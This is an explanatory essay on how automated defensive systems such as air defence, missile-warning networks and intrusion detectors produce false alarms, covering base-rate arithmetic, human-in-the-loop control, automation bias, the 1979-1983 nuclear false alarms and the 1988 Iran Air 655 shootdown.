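# How automated defensive systems come to harm the people they protect

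## How an automated defence decides, and how it can be wrong

An automated defensive system detects a threat, classifies it, and then acts or recommends an action with little human input. The best-known kind is air defence, which at least 89 militaries use to protect, for example, a ship, a base or a population from air attack, according to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Security software similarly looks for malicious files and intruders on computers, and networks of air samplers look for airborne pathogens. The technology is decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx gun that guards warships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries among the weapons that can already select and engage targets.

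All these systems separate a small number of real threats from a much larger number of harmless things, and all of them sometimes make mistakes. Some errors have killed people on the defended side. Others have disabled the computers the systems were meant to protect or raised false warnings of nuclear attack.

### One object, four steps

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that a machine can take over four kinds of work from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In an automated defence, these become detecting, classifying, deciding and acting. A coastal radar, for example, does the detecting when it picks up something 60 kilometres away.

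When the radar receives an echo, the computer opens a track, which is a record of the detected object's number, position, speed and presumed identity. An object flying low behind a hill may return no echo. Interference from another radar can create a track where there is no object, and two units that share data can assign one object's track number to another object.

Next the software compares the track's speed, height and course with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply. A correct reply indicates a friend, but the lack of one does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, since its transponder may have failed or may carry the wrong code. The typical error at this stage is misidentification, which means treating one object, person, file or sample as another. The machine,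 the operator or both can make this error. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, calls the classifying algorithms "brittle". They cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, such as a friendly jet whose descent fits the description of a missile. People can judge such cases using outside knowledge, such as a flight schedule, if they have the time and a working communications link to whoever holds it.

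Deciding means comparing the classification with the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to use force. A correct classification can still lead to a bad decision if the rules are too broad or were written for a kind of attack that never comes. The action itself can also go wrong. An interceptor's seeker can lock onto the wrong target, and a crew can misunderstand what an order will do. In security software, the action may be deleting a file or sending a new detection rule to every customer. A bad rule then breaks all the customers' machines at about the same time, unless the vendor uses a staged rollout, releasing a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing breaks.

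Errors pass down this chain, and later steps can catch them or make them worse. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which discusses a Patriot accident, warns that failures of communication, identification and fire control occur at different points and combine in ways that are hard to predict. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines "failure" broadly to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, software faults, jamming and unforeseen situations.

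Organisations settle much of this years before the object appears, when they choose the rules, displays, training and radios. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and argues that fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for overseeing it. Hawley's account supports a weaker version of this claim, since the US Army changed its procedures and some of its training, but only after Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

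### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

A false positive is something harmless that the system classifies as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that the system classifies as harmless or does not notice. Avoiding both at once is hard, though avoiding either one alone is easy. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, points out that a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

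How far anyone should believe an alarm depends on a further quantity, the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everything the system examines. Call the base rate b, the share of real threats that the system catches d, and the share of harmless things that it wrongly flags f. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The first part counts the correct alarms, and the part after the division sign counts all alarms, correct and false.

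In an invented case, 10 of 100,000 objects are hostile, so b, the hostile share, is 0.0001. The system catches 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average it raises 9.9 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the system classifies that share of all objects correctly.

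Better detection hardly helps. Even if the system caught all ten threats, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that to about 50%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor in computer security. Some of Axelsson's figures, as given in course slides from the University of British Columbia (2012), describe a site with one security officer that logs a million audit records and suffers one or two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves about ten records, so two intrusions would account for only about 20 of the million. At the error rates of the invented case, the officer would face about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 20 correct ones.

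The base rate depends on the surroundings, so it can change overnight while the machine stays the same. If the invented system faced a mass attack, with 1,000 hostile objects among the 100,000, 91% of its alarms would be right. A force that prepares for a mass attack may therefore field a system whose alarms are often wrong when attacks are rare. Something close to this happened in Iraq in 2003. According to a Defense Science Board study cited by Brookings, the first 30 days of combat saw nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, and the ratio of friendly to enemy objects was 4,000 to 1.

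Many classifiers compute a score for each object and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The invented case might look like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Share of threats caught | Share of harmless objects flagged | Threats missed, of 10 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | almost none | about 1,000 | 1% |
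| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 100 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 2 | about 10 | 44% |

The high setting lets two attackers in ten through. The low setting can be less safe than it looks, because frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off, according to the University of Texas at Austin slides. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that security managers face the same dilemma, because acting on every signal is expensive when real intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

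Passing the 110 alarms through a second, independent detector with the same error rates would keep nearly all the real threats and leave an average of only 0.1 false alarms. This calculation holds only if the two detectors err for different reasons. Two displays that draw on the same faulty radar would repeat its errors, so they amount to a single check.

### Approval, veto and the time for either

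The obvious second check is a person. A human is in the loop when the system does not act until a person approves, and on the loop, also known as supervisory control, when the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human involvement. The first two arrangements are worded almost identically on a scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, which the petroleum-engineering site PetroWiki reproduces. At one level the computer performs its chosen action if the human approves, and at the next it does so unless the human disapproves. But if the operator is confused, busy or absent, an in-the-loop system does nothing, while an on-the-loop system fires. Patriot has both an in-the-loop mode and an on-the-loop mode.

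The Department of Defense uses roughly parallel terms. It calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they engage only targets an operator has selected, and "operator-supervised autonomous" if they select targets themselves while an operator can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these to "in the loop" and "on the loop", and notes that policy determines the level of autonomy as much as engineering does. A drone that can carry out a whole mission alone may still need an operator's consent to strike because its owners require it. Bode and Watts, by contrast, place the human on the loop even when a program picks the target and waits for approval, because that person only reacts to the machine's choice.

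Their stricter reading has some merit when time is short. Decision time is the interval between learning of a possible threat and the last moment at which acting, or stopping the action, makes a difference. For the earlier contact at 60 kilometres, suppose the battery must hit it at least 15 kilometres out, the interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, and classification takes 5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second takes 150 seconds to cover the 45 kilometres in between, which leaves the crew 125 seconds, while a missile flying at 1,500 metres a second takes 30 seconds, which leaves them 5.

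An officer who has 125 seconds to decide can ring headquarters, try the radio and look at a timetable, but 5 seconds leaves time only to press a button. Bode and Watts observe that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval becomes, in practice, a time-restricted veto. Such a veto adds very little because the operator has seen only the alarm, so if the alarm had a 9% chance of being right before the approval, it still has a 9% chance afterwards.

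Some conclude that the system should act without a human in such cases. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop can make results worse when a weapon has to respond at superhuman speed, as a ship's self-defence system does. Hawley accepts this for a mass attack by ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. The argument is strong where almost everything that moves like a missile is one, but it weakens as more friendly aircraft and airliners share the sky.

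Even when people have time to check a machine's output, they may not do so. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its record warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine flagged nothing. Experiments have produced both, for example among participants prescribing drugs in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition in which the problem is using the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

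Haste and boredom both encourage that replacement. Hawley writes that people are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong, and that long trouble-free periods make them complacent. An operator who has heard that a system is "99.9% accurate" but doesn't know about base rates will also treat an alarm with a 9% chance of being real as nearly certain. Kahn and colleagues include a case of the opposite fault, in which bias against the automation caused harm.

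### Mistakes that can be undone, and the people who bear them

If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, there are about ten false alarms for every real one. Acting on all of them makes sense only if letting a threat through is at least ten times as bad as acting against something harmless. That is easily true of blocking a login, because the user can ring the help desk and get back in, but it is seldom true of firing at what may be an airliner.

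An action is reversible if someone can undo it in time and at a bearable cost. A missile hit is irreversible, but much of what security software does falls between reversible and irreversible. For example, the software can restore a file from quarantine, but if the computer needed that file to start, a technician may have to repair the machine by hand. An action that looked reversible in testing can therefore be very expensive to undo across a few million machines.

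When the only weapon available does irreversible harm, waiting may be the only choice that can still be corrected. Brookings reports a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed platform moves closer for a better look, at the risk of being destroyed. A battery defending a city has less room to wait, because delay puts other people at risk. The Department of Defense says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission, and does not mean never engaging.

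Whether a risk of error is acceptable may depend on who bears it. The protected are the people a system exists to keep safe: a force's own troops and allies, a state's own civilians, or the users of a product. An attack by a force on its own side or its allies is called fratricide, or friendly fire. Bystanders, such as the passengers of a foreign airliner passing a warship, neither pose the threat nor fall under the system's protection. A friendly battery that endangers a pilot may also protect the airfield where the pilot lands, but the airline passenger gets nothing in return for the risk and had no say in setting the threshold.

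### Counting from accidents

Most of the detailed public evidence about these systems comes from inquiries into disasters. Nobody investigates when a crew rightly holds its fire or a detector rightly stays silent, and many near misses leave no public record. An accident report can show how a particular wrong classification arose and why nobody stopped it, but it cannot give a failure rate, which also requires a count of the times the system worked.

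The fratricide rate depends heavily on what the fratricides are counted against. Hawley gives two fratricides among 11 Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003, which is 18%. Against the 41,000 sorties of the first 30 days, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but neither can be used to predict the rate in the next war, which will have its own base rate. Hawley thinks specialists across the field predict the kinds of error very well but their number and timing very badly.

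Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a crew's decision. After one of the 2003 losses, an Army board found that the officer in charge had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, saying that the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do.

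## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

Nuclear warning networks detect and classify possible attacks, but people decide whether to respond and carry out any response. The United States and the Soviet Union each built a network so that their leaders would learn of a missile attack before the warheads landed. Between 1979 and 1983, both networks reported attacks that were not happening. No such attack has ever occurred, so every alarm so far has been false. Declassified memoranda and later interviews record, sometimes to the minute, how the officers on duty concluded that the warnings were false.

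### Satellites, radars and three conferences

A Soviet missile launched from land would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could have taken less. American satellites watched for the infrared glow of rocket motors, and radars on the ground then looked for the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms, describes this double check as a fundamental feature of the design. The two kinds of sensor depend on different physics, so glare that triggers an infrared detector should not appear on radar. However, the radars detected missiles later than the satellites did. Radars facing the oceans could pick up a submarine's missiles within minutes of launch, and those facing the Soviet Union would pick up land-based missiles several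 minutes after that.

The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers processed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's results with the data from the sensors.

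When something suspicious appeared, the duty officers at the four posts assessed the data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

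Computer faults caused two of those four false warnings. The other two involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles for training, and one at first seemed to threaten the United States. A second sensor can expose a mistake like the one in Oregon, but it would only have confirmed the March launches, because the missiles were real and only their destination was in doubt.

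### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing software for its new 427M computer system with a simulated Soviet attack. The simulation crossed into the live warning display, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The staff could not tell at once that it was a test, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is the official account given to President Carter, most of it written by Harold Brown, the defence secretary.

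Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that other evidence contradicted the warning. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then precautions had begun. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The New York Times, as summarised in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, reported that missile bases had gone on "low level alert".

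Accounts also disagree about how quickly NORAD caught the error. According to Brown, inconsistencies began to emerge there after about a minute. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD officers told Senator Hart they had seen a very high probability of a false alarm almost from the outset. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's statement of confidence that no attack was under way. In the heading of a later document release, the National Security Archive stated the opposite, that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The first three accounts are consistent if the staff had doubts early but took eight minutes to state formally that there was no attack. The fourth is inconsistent with all three. Brown and the NORAD officers had reason to make the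 response look quick, so eight minutes is the safer figure for NORAD's formal conclusion.

Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, gives a more alarming account in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and wrote it down years later. His account is hard to reconcile with Brown's claim that two command posts had doubts within sixty seconds, unless word of those doubts was slow to reach the White House.

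Nobody established exactly how the test data got through. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular account that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The organisation's part is clearer, since NORAD was testing on its operational computer despite having recognised the danger. It had asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

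### June 1980: missiles at some command posts and none at others

The next failure began with a flicker. On 28 May 1980 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the Maryland post's showed 9,000, in each case for about six seconds. Nobody had time to react. Six days later, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, the false data came back and stayed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

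| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 missiles, soon 200. Other posts: none | SAC checked with NORAD |
| Under 2 | SAC: display cleared after a short time | SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| Soon after | Pentagon: 220 missiles, all shown as already landed | The Pentagon moved up to a threat assessment conference |
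| 32 | | The Pentagon ended the conference |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference triggered further precautions. The Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post to launch, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming. The National Security Archive says it stayed in the air for several hours.

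The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The chip, which was in a device that prepared these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so it did not show the false numbers, and the staff there could not see what their equipment was sending out.

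Seven months after the November alarm, NORAD was still looking for faults on the live system. After the 3 June alarm, engineers added software to catch the error, then ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software failed to stop it. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 in Maryland, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays. The duty officers did not go beyond the lowest-level conference, and the president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

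SAC's officers had followed their instructions, which were to ready the bombers on any indication of attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, traced these instructions to the earlier decision to stop keeping some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, as the United States had done in the 1950s and 1960s. With the bombers on the ground, crews had to respond to every warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft on the runway. The change avoided the hazards of armed flights but led to a number of false starts, which crews could easily reverse by switching off the engines.

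### Repairs

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists the changes NORAD made. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility, which it had earlier failed to get, so that staff no longer had to test software on the live computers. New programs checked each outgoing message against the incoming data. A new screen showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. Engineers also replaced the blank attack warnings used in line tests with ordinary communications messages, so that a stray digit could no longer make a test look like an attack.

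The rule for bombers changed as well. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) sets out a procedure under which SAC would not ready its force until NORAD stated medium or high confidence in the warning, or until SAC received data directly from the sensors. Because the satellites would send data on a real attack directly to SAC, the crews would lose little decision time by ignoring a number that came from NORAD alone.

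None of this ended the false alarms. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), the head of the GAO told Congress that false events still occurred. The computers at the four posts also still processed the same data in different ways. The Air Force had identified that problem in 1980, and about half of the differences remained.

### 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet Union's early-warning radars gave it perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an attack. It built a set of satellites called Oko ("eye") to double that time, and they entered service in December 1982. Soviet designers took pride in having computers assess the satellites' data. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Oko control centre south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983.

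A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". A minute later the system reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

The most likely cause was sunlight reflected from clouds. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light from below, but that night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun happened to be in line. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the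 infrared sensor, and that successive clouds produced the successive "launches". A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov reported to the command post above him that the alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives three reasons from Petrov's later account: an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in a tense year, a real American attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and the new system was known to be unreliable. The think tank Chatham House adds that the "highest" rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been capable of such certainty in those conditions. Podvig writes that the satellite's visual picture failed to confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House says bad weather prevented a visual check. Radars had detected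 nothing either, but this proved little because missiles launched minutes earlier would still have been out of range. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

Sources disagree about how far the alarm had gone when Petrov assessed it. The Arms Control Association says Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, which implies that it could not get there without him. Forden and colleagues thought the system might already have sent the warnings to the General Staff, since Petrov described people ringing to ask for more information. Podvig now concludes that the alarm appears to have gone through the whole chain automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment, in which case Petrov could correct the alarm but not stop it. The telephone calls and the way the system handled other alarms support Podvig's account, but almost no documents are public and the evidence comes mainly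 from memoirs and interviews.

The Soviet Union later added a satellite in a different kind of orbit, over the Atlantic, so that one of two viewing angles would always be free of glare. Petrov was investigated, and he believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system rushed into service.

### How near these alarms came to war

The GAO wrote in 1981 that the American false alarms "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater disagreed, saying the June alarms had "in no way" brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and many steps remained before anyone could send a bomber to attack. A writer for the defence website Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, relying on their report and its finding that nobody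 had ever convened a missile attack conference.

That finding is good evidence that no president faced a decision to retaliate through the formal procedure, but weaker evidence that the margin of safety was wide. If Gates's story is accurate, Brzezinski was about to call Carter without waiting for the highest-level conference. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that luck played a part. Officers might have launched the bombers or done worse, in his view, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis in relations. Hart and Goldwater themselves noticed an air of confusion after the June data had been dismissed, and wondered whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack that began amid the false data. The senators' finding that safeguards remained unused in June 1980 is compatible with Sagan's concern that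 they might have failed in worse circumstances.

How close the 1983 false alarm came to causing a war depends on Soviet procedure. Chatham House holds that the alarm could very easily have led to retaliation. Podvig disagrees, arguing that Soviet forces were set up to absorb an attack before answering it. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which connected the lines for a launch order but launched nothing, and would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At least three levels of command sat above Petrov's centre. Podvig wrote for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project in 2022 that one of them would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this likely. "Likely" is the better word, because earlier in the month of the alarm Soviet forces had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and killed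 all 269 people aboard. Still, the rule of waiting for explosions did not depend on anyone's judgement of a satellite picture, and Podvig's case for it is more detailed than the case for imminent war.

### Design and doubt

In the American alarms, the duty officers could easily doubt the warnings because their boards showed the sensors' own data alongside the computers' output. The faults were in the computers, after the point where the sensors' signals split, so they did not affect the direct data. If the satellites had been at fault, as they were in 1983, the direct lines would have carried the same false reports of launches to all four posts, and the officers would have had to wait for the radars.

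Petrov had no second source to check the warning against in time, but he correctly judged it false because a real war was unlikely to start with only five missiles. The same reasoning would have been a poor guide in November 1979, when American screens showed a plausible mass attack, or during a Soviet alarm in January 1978. In the 1978 case, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official and ran it in training mode without telling anyone. The warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the site's superior command post cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

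Petrov was not the only sceptic in the Soviet forces. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as an error and disregarded it. Podvig says officers had learned to doubt the equipment because of its poor record. The same doubt would have made them less likely to obey a genuine order. Brown raised this danger with Carter after the June alarms, telling him that repeated false warnings must not cause people to ignore a real one.

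## Aegis warships: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024

The officers who judged the nuclear alarms could only advise other people, but a warship's captain has to judge a warning and can also fire in response, knowing that waiting too long could mean losing the ship. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Stark's crew never fired at the jet or its missiles, and 37 of them died.

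American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, under which captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled Airbus service from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. They were bystanders, since Vincennes was in the Gulf to protect American-flagged tankers and other US ships. In December 2024 another cruiser with the same combat system, USS Gettysburg, shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was guarding.

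The main record of the 1988 case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), often called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes and could compare them with what the crew remembered. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approved the report and added comments that disagree on some important points.

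### What Aegis does

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It can process and display several hundred tracks of ships and aircraft at once, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a study of the competing accounts of the Iran Air 655 shootdown. It also exchanges tracks with other ships over a radio data link.

Four 42-inch-square screens on Vincennes showed ships and aircraft as symbols on a map, with a line for each one's course and speed. The screens could not show altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to select its symbol, read the altitude from a small display on a console, and compare it with an earlier reading.

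Aegis detected aircraft and did most of the tracking. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew did that, using the numbers on their consoles, IFF replies and whatever they knew about local traffic. A human also had to make the decision to fire, because only the captain or the tactical action officer could release weapons.

### From take-off to missile launch

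On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes's helicopter went to investigate, and its crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in and opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule. Iranian fighters also used the airport. Nobody in the control tower told the airliner's pilot about the battle ahead.

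Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft over the runway, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. The crew labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The identification operator checked an airline timetable, which listed flight 655's departure as 27 minutes earlier. About three minutes after take-off, the same operator reported that the aircraft was an F-14, a type of American-built fighter that Iran had just moved to Bandar Abbas.

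Captain Will Rogers became aware of the aircraft at about this point. According to Crist, the first thing anyone told him was that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring challenges. Rogers therefore never considered the aircraft merely unidentified. Fogarty put the time between Rogers's first awareness of a possible threat and the decision to fire at roughly three minutes and 40 seconds.

Rogers was still fighting the boats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. Vincennes radioed the commander of the American task force that it would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away unless the aircraft turned back. The commander agreed, but said to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

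When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Waiting much longer was risky because the ship's missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles, and the Maverick missiles in Iran's inventory could reach 13 miles. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was a little over 10 miles away, and the first missile struck it at 8 miles.

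Rogers gained nearly two minutes to decide by holding fire, and Fogarty gave him credit for this. The delay did not help, because the only important new information he received in that time was wrong.

### A code from another aircraft

The F-14 report came from a single IFF reply. IFF equipment replies in several modes. Any aircraft can use Mode III, and flight 655 did so throughout, with the code its control tower had assigned. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped to use it. But the operator saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

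The investigators traced this to a design quirk. When the operator selected the aircraft at take-off, the IFF equipment began accepting replies from the aircraft's distance at that moment, within a window called the range gate. The operator had to move the window by hand to follow the aircraft, but left it in place for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew out of it. The equipment therefore displayed replies from the airfield as if they came from the Airbus. That day a layer of air near the sea was also bending radio signals along the surface, which let the ship pick up transmissions from much farther away than usual. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code, though nobody established which one.

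The ship's main computer correctly held only the Mode III code for flight 655, and the Mode II code never appeared on the operator's equipment again. Several of the crew also believed that someone in the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, so the doubtful Mode II reading seemed to have independent confirmation. The operator in that room denied making such a report.

Crowe denied that this error was critical. He argued that without it the aircraft would have stayed an "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But Crowe overlooked the label's effect on other people. Crist wrote that from the moment of the report the air-defence team was convinced it faced an F-14. The task force commander, who had no live data to check the identification against, cited it as one reason for agreeing to the shot. The commander's approval depended entirely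 on the cruiser's own report, so it only appeared to be a second check on the cruiser's judgement.

### Clues that fitted an airliner equally well

Fogarty listed sixteen considerations behind the decision to fire. Most of them would have looked much the same whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner, so they should not have changed the odds that it was a fighter.

The airliner did not answer Vincennes's warnings, which were sent on the military and international distress frequencies. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The airliner's pilots should have been listening to the international frequency, and Crowe called their failure to do so negligent. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy climbing and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make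 clear which aircraft they were for, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter". On 8 June, an airliner challenged by an American ship had turned as directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

The lack of radar signals did not count for much in the airliner's favour either, because a fighter could attack with its radar off. Flying inside a civilian air corridor proved little, because an attacker might use one as cover. According to an existing instruction, a suicide attack would probably come from a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. Under that instruction, an airliner's pilot could do almost nothing to prove the aircraft harmless except answer the radio or turn away.

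When the evidence fits an airliner and a fighter about equally well, the identification should depend mostly on how often each flies in the area, and airliners flew there more often. More than 1,700 commercial flights crossed the area in a week. Iranian F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas about once a day over the previous eight days, while the investigators listed ten civilian flights from there on 3 July. Several of the ten share a flight number and departure time, so the actual number was probably six. Iranian aircraft had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and there was no record of F-14s dropping bombs.

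In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. A crew thinking of the aircraft that ships challenged, rather than all air traffic, would have expected a military one. Iranian fighters had also taken off from Bandar Abbas during a clash in the same waters in April, so an aircraft leaving that airfield and heading toward a gunfight was more suspicious than it would have been on a quiet morning, though nobody can say by how much.

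Only two pieces of evidence pointed clearly to an attack, the Mode II code and a report that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, and both were false.

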